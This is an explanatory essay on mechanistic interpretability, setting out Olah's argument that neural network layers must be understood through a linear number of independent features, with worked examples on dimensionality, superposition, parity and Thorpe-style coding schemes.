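# Why explaining a neural network by a linear number of independent features matters for interpretability

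## What reverse engineering a network has to explain

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Engineers choose a network's design and training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on examples. Reading those numbers afterwards does not reveal how the network recognises a dog or finishes a sentence. Researchers call their work reverse engineering, after the practice of recovering how a program works from its compiled machine code. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for an analysis to count as mechanistic. It must examine the network's internals and support causal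 claims by intervening on them, for example by switching a component off and recording what changes.

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made an influential argument that explaining a neural network requires breaking it into parts that can be understood separately, because the network can be in far too many states for anyone to explain them one at a time. He set out the problem in the informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) and returned to it a year later.

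### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function that works in stages, or layers. Its input is a list of numbers. For an image, these are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A layer consists of many small units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice of function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. For inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the neuron's output is then

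$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + b)$$

A neuron's output is called its activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector, which is a point in the layer's activation space. This space has one dimension per neuron, so three neurons give a three-dimensional space and four thousand neurons give a four-thousand-dimensional one. Each axis corresponds to one neuron, but the space also has many other directions, such as the one along which the activations of the first two neurons increase together. A network may represent something along one of these other directions, in which case no single neuron matches it.

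Current language models are mostly transformers, and these need one addition. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) contains neurons of the kind just described. The stream also has an activation space, but no nonlinear function acts on its axes one by one, so nothing makes those axes special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore typically reserves the word "neuron" for spaces whose axes are special.

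### The curse of dimensionality

The volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives a line ten cells, a square a hundred, a cube a thousand, and a space of $d$ dimensions $10^d$. In machine learning, the "curse of dimensionality" usually means that the training examples fall into a vanishingly small share of these cells, yet the network must give sensible outputs in all the others. Olah pointed out that a person trying to understand the network faces the same problem, because examining what it does in each region takes time exponential in the number of dimensions.

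No programme of testing could cover a noticeable fraction of an image classifier's possible inputs. Image classifiers often take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be $2^{150528}$ possible pictures, a figure with more than 45,000 digits. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

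Inspecting a network's hidden layers is not enough to explain it. The activations of a hidden layer also form a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a researcher cannot catalogue those vectors one by one either.

### The comparison with a compiled program

Olah's way out starts from the fact that people do manage to reverse engineer software. The comparison was not new. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, had likened a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions and its neurons to registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. Olah carried the comparison through the whole machine:

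| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable | Neuron, or direction in activation space |

An ordinary program also accepts an astronomical number of inputs, and its memory is a high-dimensional space. Programmers can still understand it, because the code describes its behaviour and does not get longer as the number of possible inputs grows. A network's parameters are a finite description too, if someone can learn to read them. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but operating systems are also very large, and engineers have often figured out how they work. Olah did not expect short answers, and he thought the work would be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

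A reader can't understand a line of code such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. A compiled program has no variable names, and its instructions refer only to positions in memory. A reverse engineer has to work out which stretches of memory form one variable, then what each variable holds. Once she knows that one location stores an account balance and another stores a date, she can reason about the balance without knowing the date. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes this gain as replacing an exponential volume with a linear number of features.

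Weights pose the same difficulty. Suppose the weight from neuron A to neuron B is 0.7. Each extra unit of activation in A then adds exactly 0.7 to the sum inside B, but knowing this doesn't explain what the network is computing. If A responds to wheels and B to cars, we can read the weight as part of an algorithm in which wheels count as evidence for a car. If A also responds to cat faces, the weight is ambiguous again. Voss and colleagues studied a readable case in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They examined the weights coming into a neuron that detects cars and found that it broadly responds to windows above wheels. They saw this by using feature visualisation on the incoming weights at each position. This technique produces an image of what a neuron or direction responds to, whereas the numbers alone would have shown only some spatial pattern.

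The comparison is weak in one respect, because programmers and hardware both favour tidy memory, in which most bytes hold one thing, while nobody tidies a network during training. Olah saw a partial substitute in the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so often leads to single neurons lining up with what the network represents. But he conceded that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still counts this among the main obstacles to understanding a transformer. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that activations must split into separately understandable pieces if people are to understand networks the way they understand programs. Whether activations do split this way is an empirical question on which software provides no evidence, and the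 essay assumes that they do.

### Ways round the problem

Some approaches to interpretability don't need this decomposition. For example, one can fully understand a toy network with only a few inputs by inspecting its whole input space. The curse of dimensionality makes this impractical for networks large enough to be useful.

Another option is to explain the network's behaviour only near one input. Saliency maps do this for images by using the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would shift if the pixel changed slightly. However, each map covers only one image. Barez and colleagues add that such maps can pick out influential regions of the image without revealing how the network represents or uses them, and that different saliency methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

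Researchers can avoid the intermediate variables in a few special architectures, but not in most networks. Olah mentions transformers with attention layers and no MLPs, where linearity lets a researcher describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, which people generally understand already.

Olah argues that even if we tried to understand a vision or language network only on natural inputs, an approach he was once invested in, those inputs must still vary along very many dimensions. Almost every possible grid of pixels is noise, and real photographs occupy a thin, curved region of the input space called the data manifold. Yet an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side, and each such change is another way to move through the manifold.

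Measurements of image collections are relevant to this reply but don't settle it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated that describing the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, takes between 26 and 43 variables. That is probably fewer than Olah's example would lead a reader to expect, but still a lot for case-by-case inspection. Dividing the range of each of 26 variables into ten intervals gives $10^{26}$ cells, and a computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about three billion years. Two intervals per variable would give only 67 million cells, which a computer could check easily but a person could not. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how finely the network's behaviour varies. The estimates are also uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight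 methods on the same 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1. Seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85.

Another reason to doubt the restriction, which does not depend on any count, is that an explanation that holds only on familiar data leaves out unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested range of inputs among the things people most need mechanistic analysis for.

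Many people's first instinct is to break the network into modules, parts that each do one job and have few connections to the rest. Olah thinks this would help, but he considers it less important than finding variables with coherent meanings. A patient engineer can follow a program written as one giant function, though with difficulty, but not one whose memory doesn't divide into such variables. He adds that features would provide an extreme form of modularity, because each weight would connect two things we understand and could be read alone. He bases this argument on experience with software and offers no experiment to support it. It is consistent with the example of the 0.7 weight, which stays unreadable however small the module around it.

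### What counts as a feature

The pieces Olah wants are features, a word he and his colleagues adopted for the properties they had seen neurons and directions respond to. These include curves, dog heads at a particular angle and famous people in image networks, and the difference between male and female words in language models. A definition that fits these cases has proved hard to write, and Elhage and colleagues tried three.

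Under the loosest definition, a feature is any function of the input, so a list of features would never end. "Cat" and "car" would be features, but so would "cat plus car", which looks like an arbitrary mixture of the two.

A stricter definition of a feature, which admits only properties that humans understand, excludes too much. AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and it would be odd not to count that structure as a feature.

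Elhage and colleagues had a third definition in mind when they wrote their paper, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to check whether a property meets it if current networks represent that property only in polysemantic neurons. They thought it important not to settle on a definition too early.

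Olah leaned towards another wording, in which features are whatever independent units a representation decomposes into. Features are independent in this sense if the meaning of one does not depend on the values of the others, a property Elhage and colleagues call decomposability. Such features can still be statistically correlated. Wheels and windows usually appear together in photographs, but one can know what "wheel" means in a network without checking whether "window" is active. The features' directions also need not be linearly independent. A drawback of Olah's wording is that it makes "networks decompose into independent features" close to true by definition. The open question is then whether a given network contains any such units, and how many.

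Later writers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. This definition no longer requires independence, and the structure need not be a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions and components of circuits (the connected sub-networks that carry out a task), and attributes this variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that "feature" has an exact meaning in the mathematical theory of deep learning, but that this meaning offers little help with interpretation, while the sense used in interpretability generally lacks a precise mathematical form.

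Separating two meanings of "feature" would avoid some of the confusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use the word both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or direction, and for the property in the world that it represents, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The two need not match one to one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may represent refusal in other ways too, in which case one content would have several vehicles.

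Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If this view is correct, two researchers could list different numbers of features for the same layer and both be right.

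## Counting states and counting features

Splitting a layer into features helps only if there are far fewer features than states. Olah closes his 2023 note with this claim about layers that work by composition, which represent an object through several features active together, such as "red" and "square". He writes that people can understand such layers through "a linear number of independent features" instead of an exponentially large space of states, and that this "seems critical if we hope to truly understand neural networks".

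The note is informal. Olah warns that it may contain mistakes and asks readers to treat it like ideas that a colleague is sharing. He doesn't list his premises, but together with his 2022 essay the reasoning comes to this:

1. The number of states a layer can take grows exponentially with the number of things it represents, so nobody can explain the states one at a time.
2. The layer's representation splits into $n$ features, and the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others.
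3. Every state is a combination of these features, so a person who knows what the features mean can work out what any state means.
4. This takes $n$ explanations, whereas $n$ features can form exponentially many combinations.
5. People can therefore understand the layer through a list whose length is linear in the number of features.
6. No other approach gets round the exponential number of states in networks of a useful size.
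7. Finding such a list is therefore critical to understanding neural networks.

The note gives reasons to think that a linear list is possible, but not that nothing else would work, and "critical" is Olah's own judgement. The only support for it comes from the alternatives in his 2022 essay, each of which covers only limited cases. Reviewing those alternatives can't rule out an approach that nobody has thought of yet.

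Premise 2 is the property that Elhage and colleagues call decomposability. They consider it the most important of the properties they discuss, and they hypothesize that it is widespread in neural networks. They point out that it isn't enough by itself, because researchers must also be able to find the features. If each feature has its own direction in activation space, the search is at least well defined.

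### Three meanings of "independent"

"Independent" has at least three meanings that matter here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The meaning in Olah's argument is that a person can understand each feature alone. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turned this into a formula. Write a layer's state as a sum of feature contributions $z_1 + z_2 + \dots$, and let $e(z)$ be the explanation of $z$. The features have what they call independent additivity if

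$$e(z_1 + z_2 + \dots) \approx e(z_1) + e(z_2) + \dots$$

so that explaining the features separately explains them together. For explanations in words, "adding" mostly means stringing adjectives together, as in "big blue bouncy ball". Language also shows how this can fail. A fake gun is not something that is fake and also a gun, and nobody could work out the phrase from separate entries for "fake" and "gun".

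Features need to be independent so that a person can understand each one without checking what it does alongside every other. A list of 25,000 features contains more than 312 million pairs, and far more triples and larger sets, which is more than anyone could hold in mind.

The features need not be fully independent. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow them to form small trees in which, for example, "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. A reader then has to understand each tree as a unit. Suppose 60 on/off features fall into 20 groups of three, and each group can be understood without the others. The reader then has 20 × 8 = 160 group settings to learn. With six groups of ten there are 6,144, and with a single group of 60 there are about $10^{18}$. Olah's argument therefore still holds when some features depend on each other, provided the groups stay small.

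Features don't need to be statistically independent for people to understand them one at a time. Two features are statistically independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. This is rarely true of features in real images, where wheels and windows, for example, are correlated.

Statistical independence does not guarantee that each feature can be understood on its own. Suppose one neuron records the toss of a fair coin, and another records whether a second fair coin landed the same way. The two neurons are statistically independent, but the second neuron gives no information about how the second coin landed unless the first neuron's value is also known.

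Correlation affects which features a network learns, but it doesn't change what it takes to understand them afterwards. For example, when Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that had room for only one of two correlated features, the networks stored a blend of the two.

Features are linearly independent if none of their directions is a weighted sum of the others, and a space with $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ such directions. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so its features cannot all be linearly independent. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, and the layer exhibits superposition when $W^TW$ has no inverse. With $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, $W^TW$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of rank at most $m$, so it has no inverse when $n > m$.

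A small case makes the cost visible. Place three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$(1, 0), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a layer represents three features as directions in a plane, and the three directions add up to zero. If all three features are active at strength 1, the layer's activations are the same as if none were. So even if each feature has a clear meaning, the feature values can't always be recovered from the activations. If feature values are never negative and at most two features are active at a time, each point in the plane corresponds to only one set of feature values.

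The axes of a layer's neurons are linearly independent by construction, yet many neurons respond to several unrelated things and make little sense alone. Olah's argument therefore requires features that people can understand individually, but those features don't have to be statistically or linearly independent.

### Six attributes of ten values

Suppose a layer represents one object by six attributes: its shape, colour, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. If each attribute takes one of ten values, there are 1,000,000 ($10^6$) possible states but only 60 features, such as "red" or "square". At a minute each, examining every feature would take an hour, while examining every state would take about eight years of full-time work. A seventh attribute with ten values would add only ten minutes to the time needed for the features, but would multiply the time needed for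 the states by ten.

(The number of states is as low as a million because an object has only one colour and one shape. If all 60 features could be on or off freely, there would be $2^{60}$ combinations, or about $10^{18}$.)

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives the general rule that $n \cdot k$ factors can explain the $n^k$ combinations of $k$ attributes with $n$ possible values each. The paper makes no assumption about how often the values occur together.

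So far this concerns only what the states mean. A reverse engineer also wants to know what the network does with them. Take a neuron in the next layer, and look at the sum inside it before it applies its nonlinear function. In principle this sum could be a different number for each of the million states. But suppose the layer is linear in the sense that its activation vector is a sum of one vector per attribute value:

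$$a = u_{\text{shape}} + u_{\text{colour}} + \dots$$

The neuron multiplies the activations by its weights $w$ and adds its bias $b$, which gives

$$w \cdot a + b = b + w \cdot u_{\text{shape}} + w \cdot u_{\text{colour}} + \dots$$

Each attribute value then has its own fixed effect on the neuron, whatever the other attributes are.

This description has 60 effects and a constant, but six of these 61 numbers are redundant. Raising all ten colour effects by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 leaves every sum unchanged, and the same is true for every other attribute. So 55 numbers are enough. The simplest way to find them is to measure the sum for a baseline object, then change one attribute at a time. Each of the six attributes has nine other values, so this takes 1 + 54 = 55 measurements. If the baseline gives 2.0, making the object red adds 1.5, and making it square subtracts 0.5, then we can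 calculate without measuring it that a red square must give 3.0.

If someone does measure the red square and gets 5.0, there is an interaction: redness and squareness together have an extra effect of 2.0. Allowing for interactions between pairs of attributes means adding a number for every pair of non-baseline values. Each of the six attributes is either at its baseline, which is one option, or at one of nine other values, so the full count comes from expanding

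$$(1 + 9)^6 = \sum_{j=0}^{6} \binom{6}{j} 9^j$$

where $j$ is the number of attributes involved in an effect.

| Effects included | Numbers added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Single attributes | 6 × 9 = 54 | 55 |
| Pairs | 15 × 81 = 1,215 | 1,270 |
| Triples | 20 × 729 = 14,580 | 15,850 |
| Sets of four | 15 × 6,561 = 98,415 | 114,265 |
| Sets of five | 6 × 59,049 = 354,294 | 468,559 |
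| All six together | 531,441 | 1,000,000 |

A description that includes every interaction is as long as the table of states it was meant to replace. Stopping at pairs or triples makes it much shorter, though it still grows fast. For 100 attributes with ten values each, the single effects take 901 numbers, adding pairs brings the total to 401,851, and adding triples brings it to about 118 million. That is far fewer than the $10^{100}$ states, but still too many for a person to read.

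Even when a layer is linear, its features interact once the next neuron applies its nonlinear function. For example, if a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1, and "red" and "square" each add 1 to its input, it outputs 0 for an object with only one of these properties and 1 for a red square. Because the neuron responds only to the combination, an explanation of the following layer may need to list "red square" as a new feature.

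Uselis and colleagues derive this kind of sum from what networks have to do. They consider a fixed image encoder with linear classifiers trained on its output to name each attribute. Suppose that classifiers trained on a few combinations of attributes must be right about all the others, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they saw in training. Then the encoder's output has to be a sum of one vector per attribute value, and changes in different attributes have to correspond to perpendicular directions. The proof covers attributes with two values and standard training methods, and Uselis and colleagues regard the requirement of identical probabilities as an idealisation.

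In the vision models tested, sums with one effect per attribute value accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in directions relevant to the attributes, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for random baselines. Models that fit this description more closely also did better on combinations of attribute values they had not seen in training. The description therefore captures real structure in these models but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

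### A function with no separate effects

Some functions can't be described this way even roughly. One example is a version of parity, a standard hard case in computer science. The ten values of each attribute are numbered from 0 to 9, and the function gives 1 if the sum of the six attributes' numbers is odd and 0 otherwise.

If we fix the colour at any value, such as 3, and average over the other attributes, the result is exactly one half. In this averaged sense, no attribute value has any effect of its own. Fixing up to five attributes gives the same average, because the last attribute is odd for five of its ten values. A description that includes every interaction among up to five attributes uses 468,559 numbers, but its best prediction is still one half for every object, since all the information is in the interactions among all six.

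The function is still easy to explain. It adds the six numbers and checks whether the total is odd, and the same explanation works for a hundred attributes. The program is short because it works step by step and keeps a running total, whereas the list of effects has no steps and must give the result for each combination.

People still need a vocabulary of features in the parity example, because the program refers to the six attributes and someone who couldn't identify them in the layer couldn't write it. But a good vocabulary doesn't always let people work out the network's behaviour one feature at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that researchers can interpret a feature either as a result of the input or as a cause of the output, and they want it to be understandable alone in both ways. In the parity example, each attribute is clear alone as a result of the input, but its effect on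 the output depends on the other five.

This shows that the word "meaning" is loosely defined. Olah writes in his 2022 essay that a program variable ultimately gets its meaning from how the program uses it. On that view, features used only to compute parity would not have fully separate meanings, and the layer might not count as decomposable. The definition by Elhage and colleagues doesn't settle whether meaning depends on use. It seems more useful to define a feature's meaning as what it represents and to treat its effects separately. Otherwise, a single function like parity in a later layer could make "red" stop being a feature.

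Even when a small set of features describes every state, the computation on those states may have no short description. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the million states, but fewer than $2^{999{,}990}$ descriptions shorter than 999,990 bits. So fewer than one function in a thousand has such a description. For almost all of these functions, a person who understood all 60 features perfectly could do little better than list the output for every state.

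Trained networks don't compute random functions, and their parameters already describe what they do, often much more briefly than the table. But short descriptions are not always readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding closely to compression, but note that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. They say researchers are looking for computations over representations, with features as the variables. They treat the claim that humans can understand the computations networks learn as a further conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true.

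Finding a linear vocabulary of features is different from finding a short account of the computation, and Olah's count concerns the vocabulary. In some cases, researchers have found a short account without an ordinary list of separate directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) mentions toy models that represent their inputs as circles or lattices, and whose algorithms researchers have reverse engineered.

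### What the count is linear in

The length of any list is proportional to the number of items on it, so a list of features is informative only if the features are few compared with the states. This is possible when features compose, so that a small number of them can be combined to describe many objects. A layer could instead have a separate neuron for each of the million objects, with one feature for "large red square at the top left" and another for "small red square at the top left". The length of the list would still be linear in the number of features, but the list would have a million entries.

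The same data can sometimes support either kind of list. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of two features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. A researcher can describe the layer with two entries that can both be active at once, or with three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both", which never overlap. The two lists reproduce the activations equally well, but the longer one has fewer entries active on average, so a method that only minimizes the number of active entries will select it. With $n$ features, giving every combination its own entry would make the number of entries grow exponentially with $n$ again.

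One proposal is to choose the list that takes the fewest bits to say which entries are active. If A and B each occur in a tenth of cases, independently, two entries take 0.938 bits per case and three take 0.954, so the shorter list is better. If A and B always occur together, a single joint entry takes 0.469 bits, half as many as two separate entries. This measure ignores the length of the list, on the grounds that a sender has to transmit the list only once, however many cases follow. But a person has to learn what every entry means, and Olah's argument is about that initial effort.

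The list might also become very long because the network itself represents many combinations of features. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* raises this possibility for large language models. The XOR of two or more features, also called their parity, is active when an odd number of them are active. Twenty features have 1,048,555 different XORs. If a model gave each XOR its own direction, the number of features would be exponential in the number of basic ones. According to one reply in the post, a model may represent XORs by accident, or as a side effect of some other useful computation, without devoting capacity to them. A researcher could then leave them off the list of basic features, but only after establishing that the network doesn't use them.

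The number of features is also different from the number of neurons. How the two relate depends on how many features are active at once, which explains an apparent disagreement between two of the sources. Olah writes that the number of features in superposition can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues derive a limit that is linear in the number of dimensions. Both start from a mathematical result on recovering $n$ feature values, of which at most $k$ are nonzero, from $m$ dimensions. The number of dimensions has to be at least about

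$$m \approx C\, k \log(n/k)$$

for some constant $C$. If $k$ stays fixed, for example because no input ever involves more than 50 features, then $n$ can grow exponentially with $m$. If a fixed fraction of the features is active, then $k$ grows along with $n$, the logarithm stays constant, and $n$ can grow only in proportion to $m$. In the first case, a list that is linear in the number of features could still be exponential in the size of the layer.

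The count also excludes parameters. If two consecutive layers have $n$ features each, there are up to $n^2$ connections between them. That is up to 3,600 connections for the 60 features in the example, and up to a trillion for a million features. Even a researcher who had explained all million features could read the connections only if most of them were zero or negligible.

Nobody knows $n$ for a real network, and it may not have a single value. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, researchers now most commonly take the features from a list that a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, has learned from the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that such lists are not unique. Elhage and colleagues noted early on that once features outnumber neurons, researchers no longer know how many to look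 for. A language model might benefit from a feature for every person ever mentioned in writing, and they often imagine an infinite number of features, each less important than the last. A finite network can't store all of those, but a list of the ones it does store could be linear in $n$ and still take more than a lifetime to read.

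## Telling which kind of code a layer uses

A layer with few neurons can need a longer explanation than a layer with many. The length depends on the layer's code, which is the rule that assigns a pattern of activations to each thing the layer represents. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated several codes with coloured shapes, and Olah based his 2023 note on Thorpe's example.

### Sixteen objects in four codes

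Suppose a layer has to represent circles, squares, triangles and stars in red, green, blue and black, which makes sixteen objects. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (0). The patterns below are one possible version of each code.

| Object | Local | Compositional | Dense | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1000 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 1000 | 0110 | 100 100 |
| Red square | 0100 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 0100 | 1011 | 100 110 |
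| Red triangle | 0010 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 0010 | 0001 | 100 011 |
| Red star | 0001 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 0001 | 1100 | 100 001 |
| Green circle | 0000 1000 0000 0000 | 0100 1000 | 1000 | 110 100 |
| Green square | 0000 0100 0000 0000 | 0100 0100 | 0111 | 110 110 |
| Green triangle | 0000 0010 0000 0000 | 0100 0010 | 1101 | 110 011 |
| Green star | 0000 0001 0000 0000 | 0100 0001 | 0010 | 110 001 |
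| Blue circle | 0000 0000 1000 0000 | 0010 1000 | 1111 | 011 100 |
| Blue square | 0000 0000 0100 0000 | 0010 0100 | 0100 | 011 110 |
| Blue triangle | 0000 0000 0010 0000 | 0010 0010 | 1010 | 011 011 |
| Blue star | 0000 0000 0001 0000 | 0010 0001 | 0011 | 011 001 |
| Black circle | 0000 0000 0000 1000 | 0001 1000 | 0101 | 001 100 |
| Black square | 0000 0000 0000 0100 | 0001 0100 | 1110 | 001 110 |
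| Black triangle | 0000 0000 0000 0010 | 0001 0010 | 0000 | 001 011 |
| Black star | 0000 0000 0000 0001 | 0001 0001 | 1001 | 001 001 |

The local code has one neuron per object, so an explanation of the layer has sixteen entries. This code is wasteful but flexible. A linear readout, such as a neuron in the next layer that fires if a weighted sum of activations passes a threshold, can select any set of objects from it. For example, the readout can select red circles and blue squares but no red squares or blue circles. The layer can also represent any collection of objects at once by switching on the neuron for each.

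The compositional code has four neurons for colour and four for shape, so its explanation has only eight entries. A readout can select "red" from a single neuron, or "red square" by requiring two neurons to be on. It can't select red circles and blue squares while rejecting red squares and blue circles, because both pairs use the same four neurons and so give the same total. For the same reason, the layer can't represent a red circle and a blue square together without ambiguity, which is known as the binding problem.

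In the dense code, four neurons have exactly sixteen patterns, one for each object, and no linear readout can select "red". The patterns for the red square and the red star add up to 2, 1, 1, 1, neuron by neuron, and so do those for the green triangle and the blue triangle. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two red objects the same total as the two triangles, so it can't put both red objects above a threshold and both triangles below it. Most sets of four patterns have a similar problem, since a linear readout can separate only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets from the remaining patterns. The code also fails when two objects are shown at once. The red square and the red star together switch on all four neurons, which is the pattern for a blue circle.

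The mixed code represents four colours with three neurons and four shapes with another three. No neuron stands for green, but green is the only colour that switches on both of the first two neurons. Red is the only one that switches on the first but not the second. Each colour and shape therefore has its own linear readout, although there are eight features and only six neurons. This combines superposition with composition. However, red and blue together switch on the same neurons as green and black together, so the code cannot distinguish the two pairs.

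| Code | Neurons | Sets of objects a readout can select, out of 65,536 | Can it show two objects at once? | Entries in an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 65,536 | Yes | 16 |
| Compositional | 8 | 6,902 | If they share a colour or shape | 8 |
| Dense | 4 | 1,882 | No | 16 |
| Mixed | 6 | Fewer than 6,902 | Mostly not | 8 |

The dense code uses the fewest neurons, yet its explanation is as long as the local code's. For the million objects in the earlier example, a dense code would need only 20 neurons, compared with 60 for a compositional code, but its explanation would still need a million entries.

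The dense code is hard to explain because its patterns are arbitrary. If the designer had numbered the objects in order, the first two neurons would give the colour and the last two the shape. The layer would still have four neurons, but a readout could select any colour, and eight entries would be enough to explain the code. So counting a layer's neurons, or how many are active, doesn't identify which code it uses.

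### Two uses for the same patterns

Olah argues that these codes differ in two separate ways, composition and superposition, although people often place them on a single scale from "local" to "distributed". Composition and superposition trade off because both use the layer's limited set of activation patterns. A layer of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can combine freely, each of their $2^n$ subsets needs its own pattern, so $n$ can't exceed $m$. If the features never combine, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can store up to $2^m$ of them.

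Between these extremes, suppose that at most $k$ of the $n$ features are ever active together. Then the layer needs a pattern for every set of up to $k$ features:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} \le 2^m$$

Twenty neurons can form 1,048,576 patterns. That is enough for 20 features that combine freely, 184 features if no more than three are ever active together, 1,447 if no more than two are, and 1,048,575 if no more than one is. Limiting how features combine leaves some patterns unused, and the layer can use these patterns, which Olah calls "holes", for more features.

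These figures are upper limits that count distinct patterns, whether or not the features can be read back from them. Olah notes that retrieving items from a dense code takes a nonlinear function. Real activations also aren't limited to on and off. But the two strategies still compete, so a layer can't get the full benefit of both. The more freely its features combine, the fewer it can store beyond its number of neurons.

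### What "distributed representation" has meant

Olah wrote his note partly because researchers kept asking how superposition related to distributed representations, a much older idea. The term has covered both composition and superposition since at least 1986. *Distributed Representations*, a chapter published that year by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, defines a distributed representation as one in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities.

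Some of the chapter's examples depend on composition. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the weights from every unit that is active for chimpanzees. Some of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network becomes more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the adjustments to the weights from units shared by all apes largely cancel out, but the adjustments to the weights from units that distinguish chimpanzees remain. The network can generalise because the patterns for all apes share a part that represents "ape".

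Elsewhere the chapter describes what Olah would call superposition. Hinton and colleagues consider a layer that links written words to their meanings, where a meaning is a set of semantic elements. Each unit responds to a set of $w$ words, each word activates $u$ units, and each semantic element occurs in a proportion $p$ of all meanings. An element is switched on only if every active unit supports it. The chance that an element wrongly comes on is then

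$$f = \left(1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\right)^u$$

With $w = 80$ words and $u = 40$ units, the chance of an error is about $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$ if each semantic element occurs in 1 per cent of meanings, but about 0.99 if each occurs in 10 per cent. The layer can store more words than it has units, but only if the semantic elements are sparse.

Their simulation shows why such a code is hard to explain one unit at a time. A network with 20 intermediate units learned the meanings of 20 words. Removing one unit made errors slightly more common for several words instead of erasing a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

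The exponential number of combinations that is a problem for Olah is an advantage when the aim is to make a network learn. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) compare how many regions of the input a method can distinguish with how many parameters it needs. Clustering and decision trees need about $N$ parameters to distinguish $N$ regions, since each region has its own parameters. A distributed representation with $N$ parameters can distinguish up to about $2^k$ regions, where $k$ is the number of active elements in a sparse code, or the total number of elements if the code isn't sparse. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gain to reuse, since what the network learns about a feature from some examples also applies to very different examples that have that feature.

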